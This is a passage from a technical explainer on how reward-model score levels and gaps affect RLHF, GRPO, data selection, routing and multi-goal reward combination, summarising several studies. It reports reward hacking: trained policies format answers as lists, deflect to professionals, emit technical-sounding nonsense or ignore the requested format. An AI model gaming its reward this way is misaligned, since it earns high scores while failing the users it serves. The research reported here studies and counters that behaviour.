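To control the strength of the effect, they raise the last factor to the power 1/β. The result matches the tilting formula if exp(u/β) equals P(good | x, y)^(1/β), and taking logarithms gives u = log P(good | x, y). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of beating the reference is σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)), where r_ref is the reference answer's score. The reward for training is therefore

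u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

They call this the log-sigmoid-centred transformation. Centring subtracts the reference score, which removes the prompt offset. Without centring, the effect of the curve would depend on each prompt's arbitrary zero point.

In the example above, the transformed scores multiply the relative odds by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01, instead of 10. One more point of raw score raises the reward by 0.92 for an answer 3 points below the reference, by 0.38 for one level with it, and by only 0.03 for one 3 points above it. Training therefore concentrates on improving poor answers.

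Because the transformation keeps the order of the answers to each prompt, it would not change which answer best-of-n picks with a single reward model. If it changes the results of reinforcement learning, training must depend on more than that order.

Wang and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's datasets of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, treating each goal separately. The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google language model, and the reward models were versions of T5-base, with 220 million parameters. They trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, at several strengths of the KL penalty. For helpfulness, the reference was the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, it was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that".

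The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward at every KL distance from the starting model, whether the evaluator was a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data or a PaLM 2 model prompted to pick the better answer. Comparing the rewards at the same KL distance matters because weakening the KL penalty alone can also change win rates.

Training on the transformed reward also produced fewer very low and very high scores, and fewer answers that exploited known shortcuts. Policies trained on raw scores had learned to format helpful answers as lists and to answer sensitive questions by telling the user to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer.

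For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues also tried each half of the transformation alone. Centring without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as expected, because an offset has no effect in the tilting formula. The log-sigmoid without centring did worse than the raw scores, because a fixed reference of zero could be too high for one prompt and too low for another.

These results show that the gap sizes affect training, but not that the new sizes measure importance, since they still come from win rates.

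### Later tests of bounded rewards

Later experiments support limiting large rewards but give less support to the log-sigmoid. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the probability of beating a reference answer as the reward, without taking its logarithm:

u(x, y) = σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

When they average this over several answers from the starting model, the result estimates the same kind of win rate that IPO maximises. For each reward, the table shows the factor by which training at β = 1 would multiply the odds of the better answer relative to the worse one.

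| Win rates of the two answers against the reference | Raw score | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 11 | 10 | 1.09 |
| 50% and 90% | 9 | 1.8 | 1.49 |
| 99% and 99.9% | 10 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

All three rewards rank the answers identically. The three improvements are similar in size under the raw score, but the log-sigmoid gives most weight to improving the worst answers, and the sigmoid gives most weight to improvements in the middle of the range.

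Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO and had DeepSeek-V3 judge its answers against those of the starting model. With raw scores, the reward kept rising while the answers got worse, which is called reward hacking. One policy answered a request for slides on chip design in aerospace with a string of technical-sounding nonsense. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, with a correction for answer length, the policies had these win rates after one pass through the data:

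| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Log-sigmoid-centred | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the centred score | 70.8% |

Centred versions of the curves consistently beat uncentred ones, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' ablation. One reference answer per prompt was enough. But the log-sigmoid did not prevent reward hacking in Fu and colleagues' experiments. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum came close to the best result even though it only shifts and shrinks the scores, so part of the benefit may come from making rewards smaller relative to the KL penalty. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Fu and colleagues did not compare these policies at equal KL distances.

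The tilting formula cannot explain the whole benefit. With the KL weight of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used, a reward between 0 and 1 could in principle still multiply relative odds by up to e^200. They attribute much of the benefit to the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future reward. Very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable, which makes the policy updates erratic.

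Their tests on other models fit this explanation. Under PPO, raw scores led to collapse on Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B but not on Qwen3-4B-Base, where the sigmoid made little difference. The effect was also smaller under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. With GRPO on Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68 to 52 percent with raw scores and ended near 62 percent with the sigmoid. On Qwen3-4B-Base, raw scores did slightly better, at 84 percent against 81. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid did little to improve a run's best checkpoint. Its main advantage was keeping the policy good for longer.

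### Giving every prompt the same spread

GRPO makes a different choice about the size of the gaps. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers and turns each reward into an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Subtracting the mean removes the prompt offset. Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the group's rewards, also removes the unit. Four answers with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do four answers with rewards of 10, 20, 30 and 40.

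The relative sizes of the gaps within a group still matter. If A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 5, B is below the group mean and gets an advantage of −0.46, so training makes B less likely. With rewards of 0, 4 and 5, B gets an advantage of 0.46, so training makes it more likely.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that the order of the rewards alone determines the advantages only in groups of two. The better answer gets an advantage of 1 and the worse gets −1, whether the gap is 0.01 or 10. In very large groups, the policy maximises its expected reward on each prompt divided by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards. Vojnovic and Yun also find that GRPO's version of the KL penalty leads to a different final policy from exponential tilting. Using the standard penalty and dropping the division by the standard deviation would restore the tilting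 formula.

Dividing by the standard deviation replaces the original scale of the rewards with another scale. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem requires one unit for all prompts, but GRPO uses a separate unit for each, so a typical gap counts equally everywhere. If the answers to a medical question differ by ten times as much as the answers to a request for a poem, the division erases that difference. It also enlarges tiny gaps between nearly identical answers, which may be just noise in the reward model.

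The consequences are easiest to calculate when an automatic checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, as in training on mathematics problems. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that the division gives more weight to questions that the model nearly always or almost never answers correctly, and calls this a difficulty bias. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) show that training raises the average success rate p without the division, and the average of 2 arcsin √p with the division and large groups. The slope of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so in the second case an extra percentage point of success counts 2.3 times as much on a question with a 5 percent success rate as on one with a 50 percent rate.

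*What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) says this makes nearly unanimous groups "louder", which is true only in comparison with training without the division. According to Bay and Yearick's formula, evenly split groups still produce the largest updates if the contrast between right and wrong answers is the same. A group of eight with seven right answers and one wrong produces an update 66 percent as large as an even split, compared with 44 percent without the division. According to the same formula, applied to the success rates of 215,608 mathematics problems, very easy and very hard problems supply 24.7 percent of the training signal with the division and 13.9 percent without it.

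Whether this helps depends on what the developer wants. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops both the division and a separate adjustment for answer length. In its experiments, the variant produced much shorter wrong answers, but the result doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the division because both changes were made at once. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 prompts, ordinary GRPO improved the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. Dropping the division is also a cardinal choice, since it makes one point of reward count equally on every prompt. With a checker, that point is the difference between a right and a wrong answer. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, it is one unit of log-odds, which may correspond to a trivial improvement on one prompt and a vital one on another.

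## Can scores be compared between prompts?

Suppose a developer has two answers to prompt A, with scores of 1.0 and 0.2, and two answers to prompt B, with scores of 0.6 and 0.5. If the developer keeps the two highest-scoring answers, one comes from each prompt. If the reward model had scored both answers to B one point higher, at 1.6 and 1.5, the developer would keep both of them and neither answer to A. The extra point is a prompt offset, so both sets of scores give the same pairwise training loss.

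This selection depends on levels, meaning how high one prompt's scores are compared with another's. Other decisions depend on gaps between the scores of answers to the same prompt. The better answer to A leads by 0.8 points and the better answer to B by 0.1, so a developer who can improve only one reply might choose A. An offset cannot affect that choice, but the reasoning behind it holds only if a point of reward is worth the same on both prompts.

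### Selecting answers from a pool

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed Poolwise to test whether the levels still contain useful information. It takes a pool of answers to many prompts, each with a reward score and an independent quality label, keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring answers, and reports their average label. It separately reports how often the scores put two answers to the same prompt in the right order. To estimate uncertainty, it repeats the selection on random resamples of the prompts.

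The main test used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a public dataset with four answers to each prompt. One annotator rated the helpfulness of each answer from 0 to 4. Six open reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored all 1,512 answers, and each model's selection was its top-scoring 30 percent, or 454 answers. Three of the models were trained on pairwise preferences and the other three on ratings. Unlike pairwise preferences, ratings constrain the overall level of a prompt's scores, because a model that scores every answer to a prompt too high makes an error on each of them.

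To remove the levels, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had two small language models write twelve new answers to each prompt, then subtracted the mean score of the new answers from the score of each of the four original answers. This cannot change the order of the original answers to a prompt. Removing the levels made the selection worse for all six models, whereas it should have improved the selection if the levels were pure noise.

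| Reward model | Learned from | Mean helpfulness of selection, raw scores | Change after centring | Share of selection replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Pairs | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Pairs | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% |
| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% |
| URM-8B | Ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% |
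| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% |

A random selection would average 2.83, and choosing by the human ratings would give 3.73. The change in average quality equals the share of answers replaced times the difference in quality between the new answers and the old ones. For the first model in the table, the answers that entered the selection averaged 2.65 and those that left averaged 3.31, so replacing half the selection lowered the average by 0.33 points. Centring also reduced quality whenever the kept share was between 10 and 70 percent.

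The pair-trained models lost 0.25 points on average, and the rating-trained models lost 0.11. The levels of the pair-trained models were therefore useful for this selection, even though the pairwise loss did not fix them.

Centring does harm here because it changes what a score measures. A centred score measures how much better an answer is than answers from two small models. If a prompt is so easy that everyone answers it well, even an excellent answer gets a centred score near zero. Among the 454 selected answers, centring reduced the number from the third of prompts with the best-rated answers by 29 to 102, and increased the number from the third with the worst-rated answers by 28 to 91.

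The size of the loss depends on who writes the reference answers. With six answers from a third small model, Phi-3.5-mini, the losses ranged from 0.02 to 0.26 points, and the smallest was no longer distinguishable from zero. The direction was much the same on other material:

- Two commercial models that rated the HelpSteer answers directly, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, lost 0.10 and 0.22 points from centring.
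- On IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit, centring lowered the pass rate of the selected answers by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six reward models.
- On summaries of 500 news articles, which human annotators had checked for key facts, centring lowered the share of facts covered for five of the six models. The loss was clearly different from zero for four of them and at most 5 percentage points.

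Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also calculated how good each selection could have been if they had kept the model's ranking within each prompt and changed only the number of answers taken from each. The best such allocation came within 0.06 points of choosing by the ratings, while the actual selections fell 0.36 to 0.48 points short of the best allocation. Errors in ranking answers to the same prompt therefore accounted for little of the shortfall, and most of the possible improvement was in how many answers to take from each prompt. No real method could achieve all of that improvement, because finding the best allocation requires knowing the ratings in advance, including the quirks of individual annotators.

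More helpful training data does not necessarily produce a better model. In a preliminary experiment, researchers selected 30 percent of a pool of training pairs by raw score and, separately, 30 percent by centred score. Only 30 percent of the pairs in each set were also in the other. They then fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion parameters on each set, using direct preference optimization. The fine-tuned models won 50 to 51 percent of comparisons against the original model, and the AI judges preferred neither fine-tuned model over the other.

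This doesn't show that the two sets are equally good, because the test was weak. When the answers were shown in the opposite order, one judge reached the same verdict on at most 27 percent of prompts and the other on at most 12 percent. Raw selection also takes more data from prompts that already have good answers, but a developer may gain more from training on the other prompts.

### Training a reward model on the right average

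Centring changes the scores of a finished reward model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested whether training could improve the levels, using models that predict ratings. Such a model usually learns by minimising its average squared error. For a group of answers to one prompt, with scores r, ratings h and errors e = r − h, this loss splits into two parts:

average of e² = average of (e − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)².

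A bar marks the average over the group. The term with e − ē measures errors in the differences between answers, and the term with r̄ − h̄ measures the error in the level. Suppose two answers have ratings of 3 and 1 and the model scores them 4 and 2. Both errors are 1, so the difference between the scores is right and the whole loss of 1 comes from the level.

They trained three versions of the same network. The first used the complete loss. The second replaced each prompt's average rating h̄ with that of a randomly chosen other prompt, to check whether an arbitrary target for the level would help. The third left out the level term, so nothing fixed the prompt offset, as in pairwise training. They trained on complete groups of four answers to 5,239 HelpSteer prompts and tested on 1,123 other prompts. The table gives averages over five training runs for networks of two sizes.

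| Target for the prompt's level | Mean helpfulness of selection, 1.7 billion parameters | Pairs ordered correctly | Mean helpfulness of selection, 0.6 billion parameters | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct average rating | 3.345 | 75.3% | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| Another prompt's average | 3.234 | 74.7% | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| None | 3.226 | 76.1% | 3.202 | 74.2% |

At both sizes, the network without a level target ranked answers to the same prompt most accurately, but it selected less helpful answers than the network with correct targets. The difference in helpfulness was 0.12 points for the larger network and 0.10 for the smaller, with the same sign in every run. A developer who compared these two networks only on their accuracy within prompts would have picked the worse one for filtering data.

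In a related experiment, they trained on preference pairs from HelpSteer2, a later dataset that also has ratings, and included an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With 1.7 billion parameters, the network with correct averages selected answers rated 3.22 on the original HelpSteer prompts, compared with 3.16 for the network without a level target and 3.04 for the Bradley-Terry model. About two thirds of the advantage over Bradley-Terry must therefore have come from something other than the level target, such as learning from the sizes of rating differences, or the training settings, which they tuned separately for the two methods.

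Accuracy within prompts was less misleading for choosing among nine existing models. Choosing a model by the quality of its earlier selections instead gained only 0.04 points, and removing 57 prompts whose four answers all had the same rating eliminated that gain. Such prompts don't affect accuracy within prompts, but they matter for pooled selection, which should keep all four answers if they are rated 4 and none if they are rated 1.

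### Simple corrections and fixed cut-offs

Raw levels could be partly useful and partly arbitrary, in which case giving them a different weight might help. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted the formula

predicted rating = a + b₁(r − m) + b₂m,

where r is the raw score of an answer and m is the mean score of the reference answers to its prompt. With b₁ = b₂ > 0, the formula ranks answers exactly as the raw scores do. With b₂ = 0 and b₁ positive, it ranks them by centred score. They estimated the weights on half of the prompts and selected answers to the other half. Compared with raw scores, the results ranged from 0.011 points worse to 0.018 better, which is within the margin of error. The best of several other corrections gained 0.024 points, also within the margin of error.

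One of these methods gave every answer to a prompt the same predicted rating. Its selections still averaged between 3.02 and 3.15, well above the 2.83 of random selection. Levels alone can therefore help find prompts with good answers. But these tests cover only a few simple corrections, fitted to fewer than 200 prompts at a time.

A fixed cut-off is a stricter test of score levels than keeping a fixed share of answers, because it requires the scores to mean the same thing in a new dataset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cut-off for each model that kept about 30 percent of the answers in one half of HelpSteer. These cut-offs kept 26 to 35 percent of the other half. On HelpSteer2, they kept 46 to 60 percent for five of the six models and 32 to 33 percent for the sixth, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B.

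Keeping more answers may be reasonable, since the answers in HelpSteer2 came from other sources and may have been better. The kept answers had average ratings of 3.19 to 3.39, almost the same as in the original half. But between 3.4 and 8.5 percent of them had a rating below 2, compared with 0.4 to 3.1 percent in the original half. A developer who reuses a cut-off on new prompts therefore cannot expect the same amount of data or the same share of bad answers. This matters even more when a cut-off determines whether a model refuses a request.

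### Levels vary more than human ratings do

Reward models' scores depend more on the prompt than annotators' ratings do. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured this by the share of the variance in scores that lies between prompts. The share is 0 if prompts differ only by chance and 1 if all answers to the same prompt get the same score. On HelpSteer, it was 0.45 to 0.65 for 18 models, including some language models prompted to give ratings, and 0.26 for human ratings. Single ratings are noisy, and correcting for this raises the human figure to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on the assumed reliability of the annotators.

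The contrast is sharper on HelpSteer2, where the human share was about zero and the six main reward models had shares of 0.34 to 0.64. Differences between prompts' score levels there cannot reflect differences in average helpfulness, because the human ratings show almost none. Prompt length may be one source of the extra variation. When the researchers split the single-turn prompts into a shorter and a longer half, every model they tested gave lower average scores to answers in the longer half, although the human ratings hardly differed between the two.

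Whether levels help therefore depends on the pool as well as the reward model. Informative levels help to find the best answers if some prompts have much better answers than others, as in HelpSteer. If all prompts have about equally good answers, variation in level can only distort the selection.

A large share of score variance between prompts does not by itself make a model bad at pooled selection. Cubing all the scores can change that share without changing which answers are selected. The model with the lowest share was also not the best selector.

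### Why levels might be informative

In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) offer two explanations, which they call speculative, for why pairwise training produces informative score levels. One is that preference datasets contain many prompts with only a few answers each, so a network that starts as a general language model may learn one scale for all prompts more easily than a separate scale for each. The other is that some answers, such as refusals, lose comparisons on almost every prompt, so the network learns to give them low scores everywhere.

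To see how the first explanation could work, suppose a network learns from pairs of answers that a factual error lowers an answer's score by two points. Because it uses the same weights for every prompt, it subtracts two points for an error on any of them. If all the answers to a hard question contain an error, they all get low scores, even though nobody compared them with answers to an easier question. The network could add an arbitrary offset to the scores for each prompt, but doing so would not reduce the loss.

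One of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments fits this account. They replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, such as "Please respond", and scored the HelpSteer answers again. The correlation between a prompt's mean score and its mean human rating was 0.40 to 0.58 with the real prompts, but only −0.03 to 0.15 with the generic instruction. The useful part of the level therefore comes from reading the answer together with its prompt, as expected if the model were detecting errors. But the generic instruction is an unusual input for a reward model, which could have disrupted the scores in other ways.

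Hasanaliyev and colleagues tested whether the level of scores on a prompt follows a pattern. Five language models wrote 32 answers to each of 4,000 prompts about general chat, instruction following, mathematics and programming. Three small reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss scored the answers. For each language model, the researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts its average score on a prompt from an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the prompt's meaning. On prompts they had not used for fitting, the formula explained between 22 and 59 percent of the variation in average score, depending on the language model and the reward model.

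The predictions were often weaker within a single subject. For one reward model, InternLM, the formula explained 2 to 12 percent of the variation among mathematics prompts and almost none among instruction-following prompts. Much of the overall pattern for InternLM therefore came from differences between subjects.

A prompt's average score can be predictable without reflecting quality. If a reward model added 40 points to every answer about carpets, a formula based on the prompt's meaning could predict that increase. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted a similar formula to HelpSteer2, where human ratings hardly differ between prompts, and it still explained 7 to 31 percent of the variation in the reward models' average scores. Hasanaliyev and colleagues show that these averages are not random, but evidence that they reflect quality has to come from independent labels such as human ratings.

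### Labels that fix the level

Another way to get comparable levels is to train on labels that mean the same thing for every prompt. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) derived such labels from public conversations between people and chatbots. A language model rated the user's satisfaction with each answer, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, based on the user's next message. Removing unclear cases left 186,000 answers with labels from 1 to 4.

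For each answer, their reward model estimates the probabilities that its label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 give a score of 2.8. Moving all the scores for one prompt up or down changes the predicted probabilities and therefore the loss, so this training does constrain the level of the scores. The training doesn't treat the four labels as equally far apart, but the score does, because it is the label's expected value.

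Peng and colleagues tested their model on 948 new answers labelled as satisfying or unsatisfying. They measured how often a randomly chosen satisfying answer scored higher than a randomly chosen unsatisfying one, even when the prompts were different. The model did significantly better than several reward models trained on preference pairs, but it had an advantage because the test labels came from the same automatic procedure as its training labels. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested the model on the human ratings in HelpSteer. The answers it selected had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the six other models. Centring lowered that average by 0.17 points, so the levels of the model's scores were useful too, but the test showed no advantage over models trained on pairs.

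A scorer can also give scores that help compare prompts but still be poor at choosing between answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 rated four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference labels over all answers, but only 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for about three quarters of the variance in GPT-5's ratings and 81 percent of the variance in the reference labels. Much of the overall agreement therefore came from recognising which prompts had good answers.

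That agreement cannot help best-of-n. Choosing the answer that GPT-5 rated highest achieved only 21 percent of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would achieve. Ties were part of the problem, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different ratings and gave both answers the same one in two thirds of pairs. Landesberg also applied increasing functions to the ratings. These raised the overall correlation by about 23 percent on average but had almost no effect on best-of-n, as expected, because they preserve the order of the ratings.

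All five language models that Landesberg tested on a smaller sample had a higher correlation overall than within prompts. GPT-5.2 did best, with correlations of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, and achieved 69 percent of the possible improvement. Landesberg shows that agreement across a pool can be a poor guide to best-of-n, and Poolwise shows that a scorer's accuracy within prompts can be a poor guide to how well it selects from a pool. A developer therefore needs to test a scorer on the kind of choice it will make.

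### When a level attaches to a format

In theory, prompt offsets have no effect on reinforcement learning, but Wang, Shi and colleagues argue in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that something similar can still do harm. A reward model reads the prompt and the answer as one text. If every training prompt that asks for a technical article has only technical articles as answers, it is impossible to tell from the comparisons whether a high score is due to the request or to the format of the answers.

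The ambiguity is harmless as long as answers have the requested format. But during reinforcement learning, the policy may respond to a request for an advertisement with a technical article. If the reward model gives technical articles a high baseline score, the article can score higher than a proper advertisement. The extra reward does not cancel between these two answers to the same prompt, because only the article receives it, so the policy can learn to write technical articles whatever the user requests.

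The researchers trained a reward model on 20 formats. In one example, the prompt asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, and the model scored a technical article (−3.01) above an advertisement (−3.15). After their correction, the advertisement scored higher, at −4.19 against −5.76 for the article.

The correction adds a second output to the reward model, C(x), which predicts the average score of the answers from the prompt alone. Training adds a penalty of

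(r(x, chosen) − C(x))² + (r(x, rejected) − C(x))²,

multiplied by a small weight, and the developers subtract C(x) from the reward before reinforcement learning. The subtraction alone cannot move the advertisement above the article, because it lowers both scores by the same amount. The new order must come from the effect of the penalty on the rest of the network. For a single pair, the best value of C(x) is the mean of the two scores, and the penalty is then half the squared reward gap. It therefore pulls gaps towards zero, and it also favours levels that the network can predict from the prompt.

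Wang, Shi and colleagues got mixed results when they used their corrected reward model to train Llama-2-7b, an older open model. Compared with ordinary RLHF, the score on DROP, a reading test, rose from 29.5 to 31.6, but the average on MT-Bench, a conversation test, fell from 3.09 to 2.98. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons fell from 90 to 74 percent. A version that also corrected for answer length did much better, with 3.67 on MT-Bench and 88 percent on chat comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that their constraints make the reward model less accurate, and that they have no proof it will rank answers in unusual formats correctly.

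This is consistent with the finding that centring harms pooled selection. Reinforcement learning compares answers to the same prompt, so a level that depends on format can only distort those comparisons when the format should not matter. Pooled selection, however, needs levels to identify the prompts with good answers.

### Comparing gaps between prompts

Decisions about where to spend limited resources usually compare gaps. Hasanaliyev and colleagues used their predictions for routing, which means deciding which language model should answer a request. A large model tends to give better answers but costs more to run. Their router chooses the model with the highest value of

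predicted average reward − λ · cost,

where λ sets how much reward a unit of cost is worth. With two models, it chooses the larger one when

predicted reward of large − predicted reward of small > λ · (cost of large − cost of small).

Both predictions are for the same prompt, so an offset cancels, and routing would work even if the absolute scores were meaningless. But λ is the same for every prompt, so the router applies the same exchange rate between reward and money to all of them. Suppose the right-hand side is 0.5. If the large model would improve a poem by 0.8 points and an answer about a drug dose by 0.3, the router sends the poem to the large model and the medical question to the small one. That is a sensible use of money only if a point of reward matters equally in both cases.

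In their experiments, the router balanced reward and cost better than sending every prompt to the same model or choosing at random. The same reward models supplied the training data and scored the results, so the experiments show that the router can predict where a large model will score higher, but leave open whether those are the prompts where users benefit most. The router also beat these baselines on multiple-choice questions, where the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With this reward, a gap between two models is a difference in their chance of being correct, so λ has a clear meaning if every question matters equally.

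Some developers also use score gaps to choose training pairs, keeping the pairs whose two answers differ most. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tested this with scores from checklists of requirements. When its training set contained only the 10 percent of pairs with the largest gaps, performance fell sharply on two tests of instruction following. The paper attributes the fall to a lack of harder pairs, whose answers are closer in quality, though part of it may reflect the smaller amount of data. If the paper is right, pairs with large gaps are easy to tell apart but not necessarily the most useful for training.

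Ranks use neither the levels of scores nor the sizes of the gaps between them. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, converts scores from different reward models into ranks within each prompt before combining them, because the models' scores have very different ranges. This removes differences in offset and units. But averaging the ranks treats a move from second place to first as equally important on every prompt, which is why the best strategy loses in Zhao and colleagues' example.

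## What happens when several reward scores are combined?

Developers usually want more than one thing from an answer. They may train one reward model on comparisons of helpfulness and another on comparisons of harmlessness, then add the two scores with weights:

total = w · helpfulness + (1 − w) · harmlessness.

Prompt offsets cause no problem here, but a weighted sum needs an exchange rate between the goals. Gaining one point of helpfulness makes up for losing one point of harmlessness when w = 0.5, and three points when w = 0.75.

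Both scores are in units of log-odds, but each unit reflects only how consistently annotators agreed on their own question. Trading the scores one for one assumes that a difference in harm that 73 percent of annotators notice matters exactly as much as a difference in helpfulness that 73 percent notice. Neither dataset contains evidence for this, because no annotator had to weigh harm against helpfulness.

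Suppose two answers to the same prompt have these scores:

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum | Sum with harmlessness doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Answer B | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.4 |

A wins with the original scores, but B wins when the harmlessness scores have twice the spread and the weights stay the same. Doubling the spread raises the predicted share of annotators who consider B less harmful from 67 to 80 percent. The developer could cause this increase by writing clearer instructions or dismissing careless annotators, without B becoming any safer.

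Some pipelines add scores in different units. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains one network to give both a Bradley-Terry score and ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. One version averages the Bradley-Terry score with the mean rating, which treats one unit of log-odds as equal to one point on the rating scale. In the paper's tests, the Bradley-Terry score alone worked about as well as this average.

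The evaluation can also introduce an exchange rate. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the training method computes a separate update for each goal and rescales the updates before combining them. But the paper summarises its results by averaging the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, which treats a point of each as equal. On one dataset, a variant with scores of 12.87 for helpfulness and 9.58 for harmlessness has a slightly higher average than another with 12.56 and 9.82. The order would reverse if a point of harmlessness counted a third more than a point of helpfulness.

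### Requiring an answer to be good on every goal

In a sum of raw scores, a very strong result on one goal can cancel a poor result on another. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the log-sigmoid-centred transformation, want the policy to give answers that are good on all goals at once. As before, an answer is good on a goal if people would prefer it to a reference answer, and each goal can have its own reference. Their example compares a balanced answer with a lopsided one:

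| | Wins against reference, goal 1 | Wins against reference, goal 2 | Sum of raw scores above the references | Sum of log-sigmoid scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced answer | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | −0.21 |
| Lopsided answer | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | −0.81 |

The raw sums are equal because adding log-odds multiplies odds, and the product is 81 for both answers. Adding log-sigmoid scores multiplies probabilities instead, which gives 0.81 for the balanced answer and 0.45 for the lopsided one. At β = 1, training on the raw sum would leave the relative odds of the two answers unchanged from the starting model, while training on the log-sigmoid sum would multiply the odds of the balanced answer over the lopsided one by about 1.8.

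Wang and colleagues prove a general result. Suppose that the Bradley-Terry model holds for every goal and that training reaches the optimum under the KL penalty. Then the reward

u(x, y) = Σᵢ log σ(rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ,ref(x))

produces a policy in which each answer's probability is proportional to

π₀(y|x) · P(good on all goals | x, y)^(1/β).

With β = 1, this is the starting model restricted to answers that are good on every goal.

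The proof also assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, the judgements on different goals are independent. Helpfulness and harmlessness may still be related across answers, for example if detailed answers tend to be both more helpful and more harmful. The assumption is needed because separate reward models estimate how often an answer is good on each goal, but not how often it is good on both.

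How much the assumption matters depends on the win rates. The balanced answer is good on both goals between 80 and 90 percent of the time, however the judgements are related, so the estimate of 81 percent cannot be far wrong. If an answer wins half the time on each goal, the formula gives 25 percent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 50 percent. It would be 0 if the people who found the answer helpful were exactly those who found it harmful.

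The transformation still implies an exchange rate between the goals, but the rate now depends on the answer. When an answer beats its reference with probability p, a small increase in its raw score raises its log-sigmoid score by 1 − p times as much. For the lopsided answer, this factor is 0.55 on the weak goal and 0.01 on the strong one, so a small increase in the raw score on the weak goal counts 55 times as much as the same increase on the strong one. For the balanced answer, both goals count equally.

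Developers can shift these rates by moving the references. If they lower the reference for harmlessness, answers pass it sooner and training concentrates on helpfulness. Wang and colleagues used references instead of weights, guided by the weights that had worked best for raw scores. For best-of-n, where equal weights had done best, they used the starting model's median score as the reference for both goals. For RLHF, where a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness had done best, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile.

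The combined-goal experiments used the same small reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness as the single-goal experiments. An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median score on both goals. The baseline was the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores, with the weight w ranging from 0.1 to 0.9.

The log-sigmoid sum won more often than the raw sum in RLHF at every KL distance, and also in best-of-n with up to 191 answers. Unlike with a single reward model, the transformation can change which answer best-of-n picks when there are two, because it changes the scores before the developer adds them. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains in best-of-n and at small KL distances mainly to the new aim, since policies close to the starting model have little opportunity for reward hacking. At larger distances, using the raw sum led to reward hacking,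 and the difference grew.

This evaluation measures exactly the kind of success the method aims for. A developer who would accept a somewhat more harmful answer in exchange for a much more helpful one would need a different measure. Being good on every goal is a reasonable aim for an assistant, but Wang and colleagues chose that aim themselves rather than inferring from the comparisons how much harm people would accept for a given amount of help.

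### Several models of the same goal

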